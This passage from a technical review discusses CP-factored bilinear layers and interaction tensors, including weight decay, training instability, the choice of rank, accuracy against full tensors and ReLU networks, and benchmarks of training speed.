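Weight decay adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, where λ is a small positive number. For one component, this penalty is λ(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + ‖c‖²), where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The component's size as a tensor (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is m = ‖a‖‖b‖‖c‖.

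Training can lower the penalty by rescaling the factors without changing the component. The penalty is lowest when all three lengths are equal, so each is m^(1/3) and the penalty is 3λm^(2/3). Weight decay on the factors therefore evens out their lengths and, once they are equal, penalises the sum of m^(2/3) over all components.

Weight decay on the factors favours a few large components over many small ones, unlike weight decay on the full tensor T. With decay on the factors, the penalty is 3λ × 4 = 12λ for one component of size 8 and 24λ for eight components of size 1. If the penalty applied to the squared entries of T instead, it would be 64λ for the single component and 8λ for eight perpendicular ones of size 1. Decay on the factors can therefore reduce the number of components in use below R, which fits the finding of Pearce and colleagues that weight decay lowered the number of important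 eigenvalues in their bilinear layers.

The penalty also prevents components from diverging. It grows without limit if any factor does, so the sum of loss and penalty has a minimum however small λ is. In the example with two components, the penalty is about 6λn^(2/3) for large n and the squared error falls like 1/n², so their sum is lowest at a finite n. Dividing λ by 1,000 makes this n only about 13 times larger. However, the penalty leaves a small error because the layer stops short of the target.

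Weight decay works badly with a very small initial scale. As a component shrinks towards zero, its influence on the loss falls with the cube of the factors' length, while the weight decay penalty falls only with the square. Close enough to zero, the penalty always outweighs this influence, and the component disappears permanently.

### The 2014 experiment on convolution kernels

In *Speeding-up Convolutional Neural Networks Using Fine-tuned CP-Decomposition*, Lebedev, Ganin and colleagues (2014) ran into several of these problems when compressing convolutional layers, which slide a small window over an image and compute weighted sums of the values inside it. The layer's weights, called its kernel, form a four-way array with two modes for the position in the window, one for the input channels and one for the output channels. A kernel describes a linear map, with no interactions between inputs,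 so the results are relevant to fitting and training but not to what an interaction tensor can represent.

Each component of the decomposed kernel has four factors, and the decomposed layer is a chain of four thin convolutions. For a d × d window with S input and T output channels, a rank-R decomposition reduces the number of weights from STd² to R(S + 2d + T). Lebedev and colleagues used non-linear least squares, which minimises the same squared error as alternating least squares but updates all factors together.

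Their smaller network, CharNet, sorts 24 × 24 image patches into 36 classes of letters and digits. They decomposed its second and third convolutional layers into 64 components each. These two layers had taken up more than 90% of the processing time. By the formula above, the second layer shrank by a factor of 40 and the third by a factor of 55. The whole network ran 8.5 times faster on an ordinary processor (CPU), and its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.2%. An earlier method by Jaderberg and colleagues achieved a 4.2-fold speed-up for the same loss of accuracy.

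In the larger network, the image classifier AlexNet, they decomposed only the second convolutional layer. With 140 components, this layer ran about 4.5 times faster (4 times in the abstract) and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With 200 components, it ran 3.6 times faster and accuracy fell by about half a point. They acknowledge that Jaderberg's method worked better here, since they later used it to get a speed-up of 6.6 times for a similar drop in accuracy.

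The factors were hard to train. Lebedev and colleagues report that gradients in the new layers tended to explode, and they advise using a low learning rate or not training some or all of these layers. Their CharNet result comes from a network in which they fine-tuned every layer except the new ones. On AlexNet, they also tried to train the factors to reproduce the original layer's outputs but couldn't find a workable learning rate, because high rates made the gradients explode and low ones barely reduced the error. They suspected the instability that de Silva and Lim had described but didn't test this. Multiplying four factors together could be enough to explain the explosions, since each factor's gradient contains the other three.

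They also compared three ways of setting the factors in CharNet's second layer before fine-tuning. The greedy method finds one component at a time, fitting each to what the previous ones left over. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, measured after fine-tuning, so a negative number means an improvement.

| Starting values of the factors | R = 16 | R = 64 | R = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
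| Random | 9.70 | 7.64 | 6.13 |
| Greedy fit | 2.64 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Joint fit of all components | 2.16 | 0.09 | −0.52 |

All three networks in a column have the same architecture and can represent the same functions, so the differences must come from training. With random factors, even 256 components did worse than 16 fitted ones. Lebedev and colleagues conclude that good solutions with few parameters exist but that gradient descent tends to get stuck before it finds them.

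This suggests that the pre-set method is risky, but it doesn't show that training from random factors fails in general. The instability may have forced a learning rate too low for random factors to catch up, and a bilinear layer has one factor fewer per component. Pearce and colleagues successfully trained their bilinear transformers from random weights, with 2,048 components per layer. The risk is probably greater at small R, because there are fewer components to make up for one that ends up useless.

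The greedy method did worst on AlexNet, where accuracy fell by 65 percentage points with 140 components and no fine-tuning, compared with 3.2 for the joint fit. The two methods would be equally good for matrices, because the best approximation with two terms contains the best one with a single term. This isn't true of tensors, and subtracting the best single component can even raise the rank of what remains. Lebedev and colleagues give a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank two for which two greedy steps leave a relative error of 0.35, while a joint fit is practically exact.

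### Later remedies for the instability

Lebedev and colleagues proposed updating the factors one at a time rather than all at once, but left this for future work. Tarasov and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, still describe CP fitting as numerically unstable. They note that researchers often try to improve stability by constraining the factors to be non-negative, orthogonal or sparse. They give no measurements of how much any of these constraints helps, so their value for interaction tensors has to be judged from how they work.

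If all factors are non-negative, no component can cancel another, and none can be larger than the whole tensor. But such a layer can only add, so the presence of a stroke can't lower a digit's score. Allowing negative numbers in the output factors removes this limit, but components can then cancel each other again. In the example with four inputs, the components diverge even though all the input factors are non-negative.

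An orthogonality constraint makes the factors in one mode perpendicular to each other. The components are then perpendicular too, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the tensor and none of them can diverge. With ten outputs, the output factors can be orthogonal only if R is at most ten. One set of input factors can be orthogonal at R = 64, since there are 784 input dimensions, but this restricts them in the same way as eigenvectors, which could make them less localised.

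Sparsity usually comes from a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Like weight decay, this penalty grows without limit as the factors grow, so it prevents components from diverging. It also pushes each factor towards using few inputs, so any localised factors in a model trained this way can't be attributed to the low rank alone.

Another common choice is to fix every factor at length one and give each component a separate coefficient. This removes the freedom to rescale the factors, but the coefficients can still diverge, as they do in the sequence of de Silva and Lim. Ordinary weight decay seems the simplest remedy for a bilinear layer, because it guarantees that a minimum exists and does not constrain the directions of the factors.

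### Choosing R

Nobody can compute the required rank in general, so researchers choose R by trial and error. The most common method is to train or fit the model at several values of R and compare the results. Lebedev and colleagues did this one layer at a time. They found that 64 components were enough for each of the two CharNet layers, while the AlexNet layer needed 140 to 200.

The error of the fit is a poor guide to choosing the rank in such a sweep. In the third layer of CharNet, the error could reach 78% of the tensor's size without affecting accuracy. Validation loss, measured on data not used in training, is a better guide. For a layer trained from scratch, one might start at R = 8 and keep doubling it until the improvement in validation loss is no larger than the variation between runs with different random starts. For the MNIST layer, a CP form stops saving parameters at about 1,950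 components, so there is no point in going higher.

Several runs are necessary for each value of R because a poor result can mean either that R is too small for the task or that training failed to find good factors. The training loss helps to distinguish the two. A layer with more components can do everything that a layer with fewer can, by setting the extra ones to zero, so the lowest achievable training loss never rises with R. If the measured training loss does rise, the problem is in the optimisation.

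Sweeps take a lot of compute in deep networks, where each layer could have its own R. Five candidate values for each of twelve layers give about 244 million combinations. Using the same R in every layer avoids searching these combinations, but may give some layers too few components and others too many.

Pruning starts from a single model trained with a generous R, removes the components that matter least, and fine-tunes the rest. The length of a single factor doesn't measure a component's importance, because one factor can be scaled up and another scaled down without changing the component. A ranking by size therefore has to use the product of all three lengths. Even this ranking can mislead when two large components nearly cancel, since removing both may do little harm while removing just one would ruin the layer. It is safer to test how much the validation loss rises without each component,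 remove the one that matters least, and then test the rest again. One can also build the layer up, as Blondel and colleagues did by adding one vector at a time, but the AlexNet result suggests that the earlier components should then be retrained along with each new one.

The choice of R also affects what the factors look like, whereas the leading eigenvectors of an interaction matrix are the same however many one keeps. The factors of a CP model trained with 32 components need not be among those of a model trained with 64, and they may combine patterns that the larger model separates. Evidence that the factors are localised therefore applies only to the values of R that have been tested.

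## How much accuracy does the constraint cost?

The measured loss of accuracy depends on the baseline. Comparing a CP layer with a full tensor shows how much accuracy is lost to the constraint itself. Large full tensors are too big to train, so often the only practical experiment is to compare CP layers with few and many components, which shows how much accuracy is lost by tightening the constraint. Replacing a ReLU or gated layer with a bilinear one mainly measures the effect of changing the nonlinearity. A bilinear layer could be less accurate than a ReLU layer even if its rank limit did no harm, and it could match a ReLU layer even if a full tensor would beat both.

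A CP layer may score worse than a full tensor because of the rank limit or because training failed. The full tensor can also score worse on test data, because its many free weights can fit noise in the training data.

### CP probes against a full quadratic form

Lee and Kondor trained a full quadratic form and CP versions of it on the same data. Their probes have a single output, so the interaction tensor is a single matrix, and limiting the number of CP components amounts to limiting its rank. With 64 inputs, the full form has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 weights for products of two inputs, plus 64 linear weights and a constant. Each CP component has 131 parameters: two factors of length 64, a constant added to each of its two dot products, and an output weight. The CP probes have the same linear part as the full form. The table gives R², the share of the target's variance that a probe accounts for,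 over five random seeds.

| Probe | Parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CP, one component | 196 | 0.984 |
| CP, sixteen components | 2,161 | 0.992 |
| Full quadratic form | 2,145 | 1.000 |

A single component comes within 0.016 of the full form's accuracy with 9% of the parameters. Sixteen components only halve that gap, even though they have slightly more parameters than the full form.

One component can represent the target function exactly, so both CP probes would have reached an R² of 1 with the right factors, and the rank limit can't explain the shortfall. Lee and Kondor attribute it to non-convex optimisation. CP training can settle on factors that are only nearly right, whereas a least-squares fit of the full form has no poor local minima. Using sixteen components can add further error, because the surplus ones have to vanish or cancel on every possible input, not just on the training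 examples.

For a harder target, the two forms would not be equally expressive even with equal parameter counts. Sixteen components allow at most 16 positive and 16 negative eigenvalues, so the interaction matrix has rank at most 32, while the full form can use all 64. The target in this sweep is far below that limit, so the results measure how well training finds a simple solution. Measuring how much the limit itself reduces accuracy would require a target with, say, 40 positive eigenvalues.

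### When the constraint improves accuracy

In another experiment by Lee and Kondor, the CP probe beat the full form by a wide margin. The task was to decide whether a subject and a verb from different sentences agree in number, as "dogs" and "run" do. They applied 30 linear probes for simple properties to each word's internal activations in three models from Pythia, a family of open language models. This gave 60 numbers per pair. If singular counts as +1 and plural as −1, the words agree exactly when the product of their values is +1, so one component is enough in principle.

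The full form has 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830 quadratic features here, and the training set has 4,000 pairs. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Pythia model | Full form, training | Full form, test | One component, training | One component, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.927 | 0.901 |
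| 160 million parameters | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.959 | 0.930 |
| 410 million parameters | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.967 | 0.955 |

The full form fits the training pairs almost perfectly but loses 13 to 18 points on new ones, while the single component loses 1 to 3. A purely linear probe reached only 0.73 to 0.76 on the test pairs, so the full form learned something useful about the interaction, along with a lot of noise. A stronger penalty on the full form's weights might also have narrowed the gap.

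Lee and Kondor repeated the comparison with five related targets, such as agreement combined with the verb's tense. A single component beat the full form in all 18 combinations of target and model. The margin was below one point where the linear probe was almost perfect, and reached 13 points on a target where the probe was close to chance.

For properties of a single word, the order was reversed but the differences were tiny. On three such targets, including whether a word is both a singular noun and the subject of its sentence, the full form was never worse than a single component and never more than 0.3 points better. On the smallest model, the full form beat the linear probe by 2.0 points on the singular-subject target, and a single component beat it by 1.8 points.

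A standard result from regression helps to explain why the constraint sometimes helps. With n examples, p free coefficients and noise of variance σ², estimating the coefficients adds an average error of about

σ²p/n

provided that n is much larger than p. By this estimate, the full form with 2,145 parameters pays about eleven times as much for noise as the one-component probe with 196. (The formula is only a rough guide for CP probes, because they aren't linear in their factors.) If there is no noise, this error vanishes, which fits the perfect score of the full form in the first experiment. A CP probe pays for whatever part of the target its R components can't express, and more data doesn't reduce that cost.

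A rank limit should help most when examples are few or noisy and the true interaction is simple. MNIST could be such a case. It has 60,000 training images, while a full symmetrised tensor has 307,720 weights for each digit, about five times as many. The full tensor could therefore almost certainly fit every training label, so it would need another form of regularisation to do well on new images. Sharing components between outputs should also help, because the images of all ten digits then contribute to learning the same factors.

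### Overfitting that a rank limit does not remove

A low-rank model can still overfit, because even a single component can give weight to inputs that matter only in the training set. Pearce and colleagues found this in MNIST models they trained without regularisation. The leading eigenvectors, which any rank limit would be expected to keep, put weight on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Because of these weights, adding a fixed pattern only to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images was enough to make the model misclassify digits.

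Adding random noise to the training images worked best against overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no visible effect even at rates above one half. Shifting, rotating or blurring the images only changed the shape of the overfitted patches. Weight decay lowered the effective rank but hardly changed the eigenvectors, so a lower rank alone did not produce cleaner patterns.

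The outcome was different in the network that compared images with a fixed target. Its largest eigenvector measured similarity to the target and was enough for the task. Two smaller ones seemed to fit peculiarities of the training data, and they disappeared when Pearce and colleagues increased the regularisation. Limiting this network to one eigenvector would have removed the overfitting and kept the useful part. Whether a rank limit helps therefore depends on which eigenvectors contain the overfitting, and one can check this by inspecting the leading eigenvectors of an unconstrained model.

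### The missing test with several outputs

The full forms of Lee and Kondor have one output, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost when several outputs have to use the same R components. Measuring that loss would require training a full three-way interaction tensor and a CP version on the same data, which none of these experiments does.

*TensorLOB* (Gu and Mandic, 2026) doesn't fill the gap, although its comparison looks similar. Its network reads a record of buy and sell orders on a stock exchange and predicts whether the price will fall, stay the same or rise. In the last layer, each of these three classes has a four-way weight tensor in CP form with 16 components. This takes 2,115 parameters, compared with 14,403 for unrestricted weights. The network was at least as accurate as all ten competing models. At the shortest forecasting horizon, for example, it reached 83.5%, against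 82.2% for the best competitor. But Gu and Mandic didn't train a version with unrestricted weights, so the result could be due entirely to the earlier layers. Their tensors also weight single features, not pairs, and each class has its own components.

The missing experiment would take little compute on MNIST, because a full symmetrised tensor for ten digits has only about three million parameters. One could train it alongside CP layers with 8, 16, 32 and more components, using the same noise and weight decay throughout. The loss is convex in the entries of the full tensor, so training it should come close to the true minimum. A higher training loss in any CP layer would then be due to its rank limit or poor optimisation, and the test loss would show whether less overfitting makes up for it.

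### Few components against many

When a full tensor is impractical, researchers compare different values of R, the number of components. Oldfield and colleagues did this for probes that detect harmful requests, using two datasets and two layers from each of four language models. The probes performed about equally well with 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, and the researchers chose 64 for their main experiments. Probes with a single component did not reliably beat linear ones.

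A single component was enough in the agreement task, but agreement is one product by construction, whereas harmful requests come in many kinds. Oldfield and colleagues also use the symmetric form, which can't represent even x₁x₂ with one component. Their probes include products of up to five inputs, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the pairwise interactions' rank. It does suggest that for a single output, performance can level off at a small fraction of the components that a full form would need.

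Reconstructing the internal state of a language model is much more demanding. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained autoencoders, networks that translate an input into a list of features and then rebuild the input from them. Their features, called latents, are quadratic. Latent i has the value

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

where x is a vector of activations from the language model, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the matrix xxᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of x. The matrices Wᵢ are interaction matrices, and together they form an interaction tensor. They compared three ways of building these matrices:

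- In the atomic version, each latent has one component of its own.
- In the composite version, latents can mix components from a common pool, but only 0.1% of the mixing weights may be nonzero. That is about 16 components per latent on average.
- In the quadratic version, each latent can use every component in the pool.

Three versions of the autoencoder were tested on every second layer of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, an open language model. The quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite version and then the atomic version. The ranking was broadly the same on two other small models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. All errors were much higher on Llama, whose vectors are twice as long. This meant four times as many pairwise products, while the autoencoder had the same number of latents and components.

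The quadratic version is also a CP decomposition, not the unconstrained case. With 8,192 latents and vectors of length 1,024, a full tensor would have 8.6 billion entries, which Dooms and colleagues considered impractical. They instead used 16,384 components with about 168 million weights in total, or 2% of the full tensor. Nobody knows how much lower the error of a full tensor would be.

The difference between the composite and quadratic versions comes from the sparse mixing weights, which limit the rank of each latent's own matrix. It isn't an effect of R, because both versions draw on pools of the same size. In most composite latents, about five directions captured most of the weight, while most quadratic latents used nearly all the available directions. Low rank appeared here only when the architecture enforced it, and enforcing it raised the error.

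### Truncating a trained model

Image classifiers behave differently, and much of the optimism about low rank comes from them. Pearce and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output map. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit brought these networks within about 0.01% of full accuracy. Averaged over five runs, the first few eigenvectors gave similar accuracy in small and large networks. Even ten eigenvectors for each of the ten digits would fit into 50 ordinary components in total if half of the eigenvalues are positive and half negative.

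The same method gives a rougher approximation in language models. Pearce and colleagues used the top eigenvectors to predict the strength of individual features in three bilinear transformers. With one eigenvector, the average correlation with the true values was about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active, and it rose steadily as they added more. This correlation can't be converted into a loss of accuracy, but it suggests that the MNIST result is unusually favourable.

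For deeper networks, Dooms and colleagues developed a truncation method that takes all layers into account. They applied it to a χ-net, their name for a stack of bilinear layers between a linear embedding and a linear output map. The method first rewrites the weights, without changing what the network computes, so that an error at one connection between layers has a predictable effect on the whole network. It then ranks the directions at each connection by how much they contribute to the weights of the entire network and deletes the least important.

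The three-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) had about 85% accuracy. Deleting 70% of its dimensions did not lower its accuracy, and deleting up to about 90% lowered it only slightly. Dooms and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the network's weights, but they leave a bound on the loss for future work.

Deleting dimensions between layers multiplies every factor by a projection matrix. Each factor may then lie in a smaller space, but the sum still has 256 components, so the truncated χ-net is closer to a small Tucker decomposition than to a short CP decomposition. The evidence therefore does not show that 77 components (30% of 256) would have been enough.

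### Why truncation does not replace training at low rank

Truncation shows that good low-rank weights exist, but not that training from random factors under the same rank limit would reach them. The truncated model keeps directions learned by a larger model with hundreds of components, many of which turned out to be unnecessary, whereas a layer that starts with only 50 has few it can do without. The convolution experiments of Lebedev and colleagues give reason for caution, since 64 components fitted to a trained kernel did far better than 64 that started from random values.

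Truncation can also exaggerate how much accuracy a rank limit takes away. Deleting an eigenvector leaves the others unchanged, although slightly different ones might have compensated for part of the loss. Training under the limit, or fine-tuning after truncation, lets all the components adapt. A truncated model's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the best accuracy possible at that rank, and a model trained from scratch at the same rank could be more or less accurate.

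For MNIST, the results of Pearce and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. Their narrower networks had a lower limit on rank from the start, but still learned leading eigenvectors similar to those of wider networks, as long as the sizes weren't too different. For harder tasks, the safest approach is to truncate a wide model, train a narrow one with the same number of components, and compare the two. If the narrow model is clearly worse, the cause is the optimisation, not the rank.

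### Bilinear layers against ReLU layers

Dooms and colleagues also compared χ-nets with ReLU networks of the same depth. The inputs to all the networks were greyscale SVHN photographs with added noise. The table shows accuracy on the test images.

| Number of hidden layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
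| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

With four layers, the χ-net makes about one eighth more errors than the ReLU network (13.5% against 12.0%). The paper reports one figure per depth without the variation between runs, but the χ-net is less accurate at all four depths. The paper is therefore generous in describing the result as near parity, and in its abstract as equal accuracy.

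A linear model reached only 23% accuracy, while a χ-net with one hidden layer reached 83.8%. The one-layer χ-net computes only products of two pixels, plus linear and constant terms. Each further layer doubles the maximum number of pixels in a product, so four layers allow products of up to 16, but going from one layer to four added only 2.7 points. Most of the accuracy gain over the linear model evidently comes from pairwise interactions.

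The accuracy gap between χ-nets and ReLU networks may grow with longer training on the same images. Dooms and colleagues observed that ReLU networks benefited from more passes through the data, while χ-nets sometimes did not. The results are more favourable where fresh data is plentiful, as in language modelling, where Pearce and colleagues measured small differences in loss.

It is unclear how much of the SVHN gap comes from the rank limit. A full tensor between two layers of width 256 would have about 8.4 million free weights after symmetrisation, excluding biases, while the bilinear layer has 131,072 weights across two matrices and a rank of at most 256. A full tensor might close the gap, or it might overfit. Polynomials could also be a worse match for these images than the piecewise linear functions of a ReLU network, in which case increasing the rank would not help. Because 70% of the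 dimensions were superfluous, a shortage of dimensions is an unlikely cause, but there may still have been too few components. Adding hidden units to each bilinear layer while keeping 256 dimensions between layers would help to separate these explanations, because it loosens the rank limit without changing the kind of nonlinearity.

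## Do factored layers train faster?

A layer with few components does much less arithmetic than a full tensor, so one might expect it to train faster. But Ou and colleagues treat compact weights and fast training as separate aims that a factored network has to balance, and the measurements bear them out. Comparing training costs requires four quantities:

- arithmetic per step: the number of multiplications and additions it takes to process one batch of examples and update the weights
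- time per step: how long the same work takes on particular hardware
- steps to a given loss: the number of updates before the loss falls to a chosen value
- total time: the time per step multiplied by the number of steps

A factored layer that takes 10% less time per step but needs 20% more steps to reach a target loss takes 8% longer overall, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If the rank limit keeps the loss above the target, faster steps don't help the layer reach it. A fair comparison therefore either uses a target that both the factored and unfactored layers can reach, or trains both for the same time and compares their losses. With a fixed batch size, the number of steps also measures how much data a layer needs.

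### Why fewer operations can take just as long

Most networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once but need a fixed time to start each operation. Suppose a GPU does ten trillion multiplications per second and takes 10 microseconds to start an operation. The layer has 784 inputs and ten outputs, as for MNIST, and its CP form has 64 components.

The full tensor needs two operations. One large matrix multiplication computes Qₖx for all ten outputs, and a second operation takes the dot product of each result with x. Together they take about 6.15 million multiplications per image. The CP form needs four operations: two to apply the input factors, one to multiply the results entry by entry and one to apply the output factors. These take about 0.1 million multiplications per image, 61 times fewer.

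With 32 images per batch, both forms take about 40 microseconds. Arithmetic takes up half of this time for the full tensor, while starting the four operations takes up nearly all of it for the CP form. With 2,048 images per batch, the CP form is 21 times faster, taking 0.06 milliseconds compared with 1.28 for the full tensor. The saving in time approaches the saving in arithmetic only when there is enough arithmetic to keep the GPU busy.

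Moving numbers between the GPU's memory and its arithmetic units takes time too. A large matrix multiplication uses each loaded number many times, but the entry-by-entry product in a bilinear layer uses each number only once, so the GPU reads two numbers and writes one for every multiplication.

Training adds to this traffic because computing the gradients requires the two dot products of each component. The program has to store these for every example until it computes the gradients, or recompute them. Splitting one large operation into several small ones usually creates more intermediate results, although each may be smaller.

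Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025) explain in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* that the order of the multiplications also matters. They mainly discuss tensor trains that replace the weight matrix of an ordinary layer. A program that first multiplies the factors together to rebuild the full weights is always slower than the original layer, because it does all of the original work plus the rebuilding. In the MNIST example, rebuilding the tensor would take about 393 million multiplications before the layer processed any images. Applying each input factor to the image first avoids this.

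Hamreras and colleagues also warn that computing gradients through a factored layer involves extra multiplications and rearrangements of arrays. They still expect a speed-up when the ranks are small enough, but they did not measure it.

GPU makers and library developers have mostly optimised for ordinary matrix multiplication and standard layers. *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of factored networks, identifies rearranging arrays as a major bottleneck, since it moves a lot of data and does hardly any arithmetic. A bilinear layer has nothing to rearrange, so it should lose less of its theoretical advantage than more complicated formats do.

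### A benchmark with convolution kernels

In the 25 November 2026 version of the survey, Wang and colleagues timed dense and factored convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had three convolutional layers, with 64, 128 and 256 output channels. In the factored networks, they kept the first layer dense and replaced the other two with CP or Tucker layers.

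All versions were trained from random weights for 20 passes through 45,000 images, in batches of 256, on one Tesla V100 GPU with 32 GB of memory. Another 5,000 images were used to choose the best checkpoint, and 10,000 to test it. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The Tucker ratio is the number of channels inside the factored layer divided by the number in the dense layer. Prediction time is for all 10,000 test images.

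| Version | Parameters | Multiplications per image | Test accuracy | Training time | Prediction time | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 374,000 | 153 million | 78.78% | 127.7 s | 316.9 ms | 1,176 MB |
| Tucker, ratio 0.25 | 54,000 | 22 million | 72.59% | 136.8 s | 155.0 ms | 666 MB |
| Tucker, ratio 0.50 | 149,000 | 60 million | 74.23% | 130.6 s | 230.0 ms | 764 MB |
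| CP, 32 components | 24,000 | 11 million | 71.46% | 137.9 s | 166.5 ms | 665 MB |
| CP, 64 components | 43,000 | 21 million | 74.56% | 136.3 s | 188.1 ms | 666 MB |

With 64 components, the CP network took about 7% longer to train than the dense one, even though it had 8.73 times fewer parameters and did 7.23 times fewer multiplications. It made predictions 1.69 times faster, but its accuracy was 4.21 percentage points lower. With 32 components, it had 15.57 times fewer parameters but still trained no faster, and its accuracy was 7.31 points lower.

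The Tucker networks followed the same pattern. At a ratio of 0.25, the Tucker network did about a seventh as many multiplications as the dense network but made predictions only 2.05 times faster, and it again took slightly longer to train. It also predicted slightly faster than the CP network with 32 components, even though the CP network did half as many multiplications. This could be because a Tucker layer here is a chain of three convolutions and a CP layer is a chain of four, but prediction times varied too much between runs to be sure.

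The slower training is not well established either. The three CP runs with 64 components took 110, 155 and 144 seconds, and the dense runs took 119, 125 and 139, so the fastest CP run was faster than every dense run. The times also include loading the images and checking the network after each pass, which adds a similar amount to every version and hides part of any saving. A sevenfold cut in arithmetic seems to have made no visible difference to training time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of separate operations, including those for the gradients, and to the work of updating the weights.

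The evidence for faster prediction and lower memory use is stronger. Every CP run made predictions faster than every dense run, and peak memory during training fell by 43%. On a GPU with little memory, the lower memory use could allow larger batches or a larger network, which might save time indirectly.

Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many steps each needed to reach a given loss. But the CP networks were less accurate after equal training, which suggests that CP was worse on this measure too. Most runs did best after the final pass, so the networks were probably still improving, and part of the accuracy gap could be due to slower learning rather than the rank limit. All versions shared one learning rate. Lebedev and colleagues had found that CP convolutions need a low one, so separate tuning might have helped the factored networks.

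### What the benchmark implies for interaction tensors

Each entry of a convolution kernel multiplies a single input value, so a CP convolution replaces one linear map with a chain of smaller linear maps. In an interaction tensor, the entries multiply products of two input values, and the CP form limits which pairs of inputs the layer can combine.

The accuracy figures for CP kernels therefore don't apply to interaction tensors for images. Each component of a CP kernel has separate factors for vertical and horizontal position in the window, so a single component can't represent a diagonal edge. An interaction tensor doesn't have this restriction, because each of its input factors can be any pattern over the whole image.

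Timings for factored convolutions carry over only partly to factored interaction tensors. Startup time and memory traffic affect both, but factoring an interaction tensor should save more time than factoring a convolution kernel, at least when the layer is wide and the batches are large. A dense convolution is hard to outperform because it is small and has highly optimised GPU code, while a full interaction tensor is usually enormous and has no comparable code of its own.

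The saving also depends on the shape of the array. Wang and colleagues calculate that 64 CP components shrink a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels by a factor of 17.8. For a 1 × 1 convolution with the same channels, the factor is only 2, because the window has just one position and so cannot be compressed. An interaction tensor is among the shapes that save the most, because it has two full-length input modes.

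### Bilinear layers in language models

The available timings for actual bilinear layers come from language models and compare bilinear layers with gated ones. Pearce and colleagues trained small transformers with bilinear, SwiGLU or ReGLU layers. ReGLU is a gated layer that applies ReLU to one of its two projections. The table shows the final losses.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
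| Equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. This advantage disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time, so each SwiGLU step must have taken roughly 6% longer. The likely reason is the extra nonlinear function, which reads and writes every hidden value but does little arithmetic. Pearce and colleagues note that a better implementation, such as one that merges several operations, could change the result. Merging would avoid the extra memory traffic, so SwiGLU could then reach the same loss in less time too.

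Pearce and colleagues report the losses without any measure of variation between runs, though they say the result held at every model size they tried. The differences are small. With plenty of data, choosing a bilinear layer over a gated one adds almost no training time at this scale.

An informal experiment at a larger scale suggests the same. A researcher trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text and counted the batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Each model paired either bilinear or SwiGLU layers with either standard or bilinear attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Standard attention gives each pair of positions a score, then applies the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Bilinear attention instead computes two sets of scores and multiplies them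 entry by entry.

Models with bilinear layers needed practically the same number of batches as models with SwiGLU layers. When the attention was bilinear too, the model needed about 4% more batches than the standard design. That increase came from the attention, so it can't be attributed to the bilinear layers, let alone to a low CP rank.

The comparison also assumes equal time per step instead of measuring training time. In practice, standard attention ran much faster because it had an optimised GPU routine. The assumption could favour bilinear attention too much, but it could also disadvantage it on long texts. The work of standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. Bilinear attention has no softmax, so a program can reorder the multiplications to make the work grow only in proportion to the length, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of each attention head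 (one of the parallel units that compute the scores). For heads of size 128, a common choice, this reduces the work beyond 128² = 16,384 positions.

Several other features of the experiment make the 4% uncertain:

- Bilinear attention needs two sets of score weights, so the models that used it had about 10% more parameters. An attempt to build a standard model with a similar addition performed so badly that the researcher suspected a bug or poor settings.
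- In smaller models, the bilinear versions did much worse. The researcher put this down to training code that other people had carefully tuned for standard attention at that size, not to a real improvement with scale.
- There was one model per combination, so the difference could lie within the normal variation between runs.

The researcher's own estimate for bilinear attention ranged from 15% worse to 10% better than standard attention.

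Neither experiment tests whether factoring the weights speeds up training. A SwiGLU layer has the same three weight matrices as a bilinear layer of the same width, so both are already factored. The researcher behind the larger models said he had never tried to train a full tensor.

### What a full tensor would cost

The next table shows why by comparing one bilinear layer with a full tensor that has the same inputs and outputs. The first column uses the dimensions of the small transformers of Pearce and colleagues. The second doubles them, which gives a width typical of models with a few hundred million parameters. The figures for the full tensor are for its symmetrised form, which leaves out the redundant half.

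| | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the bilinear layer | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Weights in the bilinear layer | 3,145,728 | 12,582,912 |
| Weights in the full tensor | 67,239,936 | 537,395,200 |
| Ratio | 21 | 43 |

At width 1,024, the full tensor of a single layer would have more weights than an entire model in the 500-million-parameter experiment. Training with the common optimiser Adam stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per weight, or about 8.6 GB for one layer. Even without intermediate results, sixteen such layers would need about 138 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

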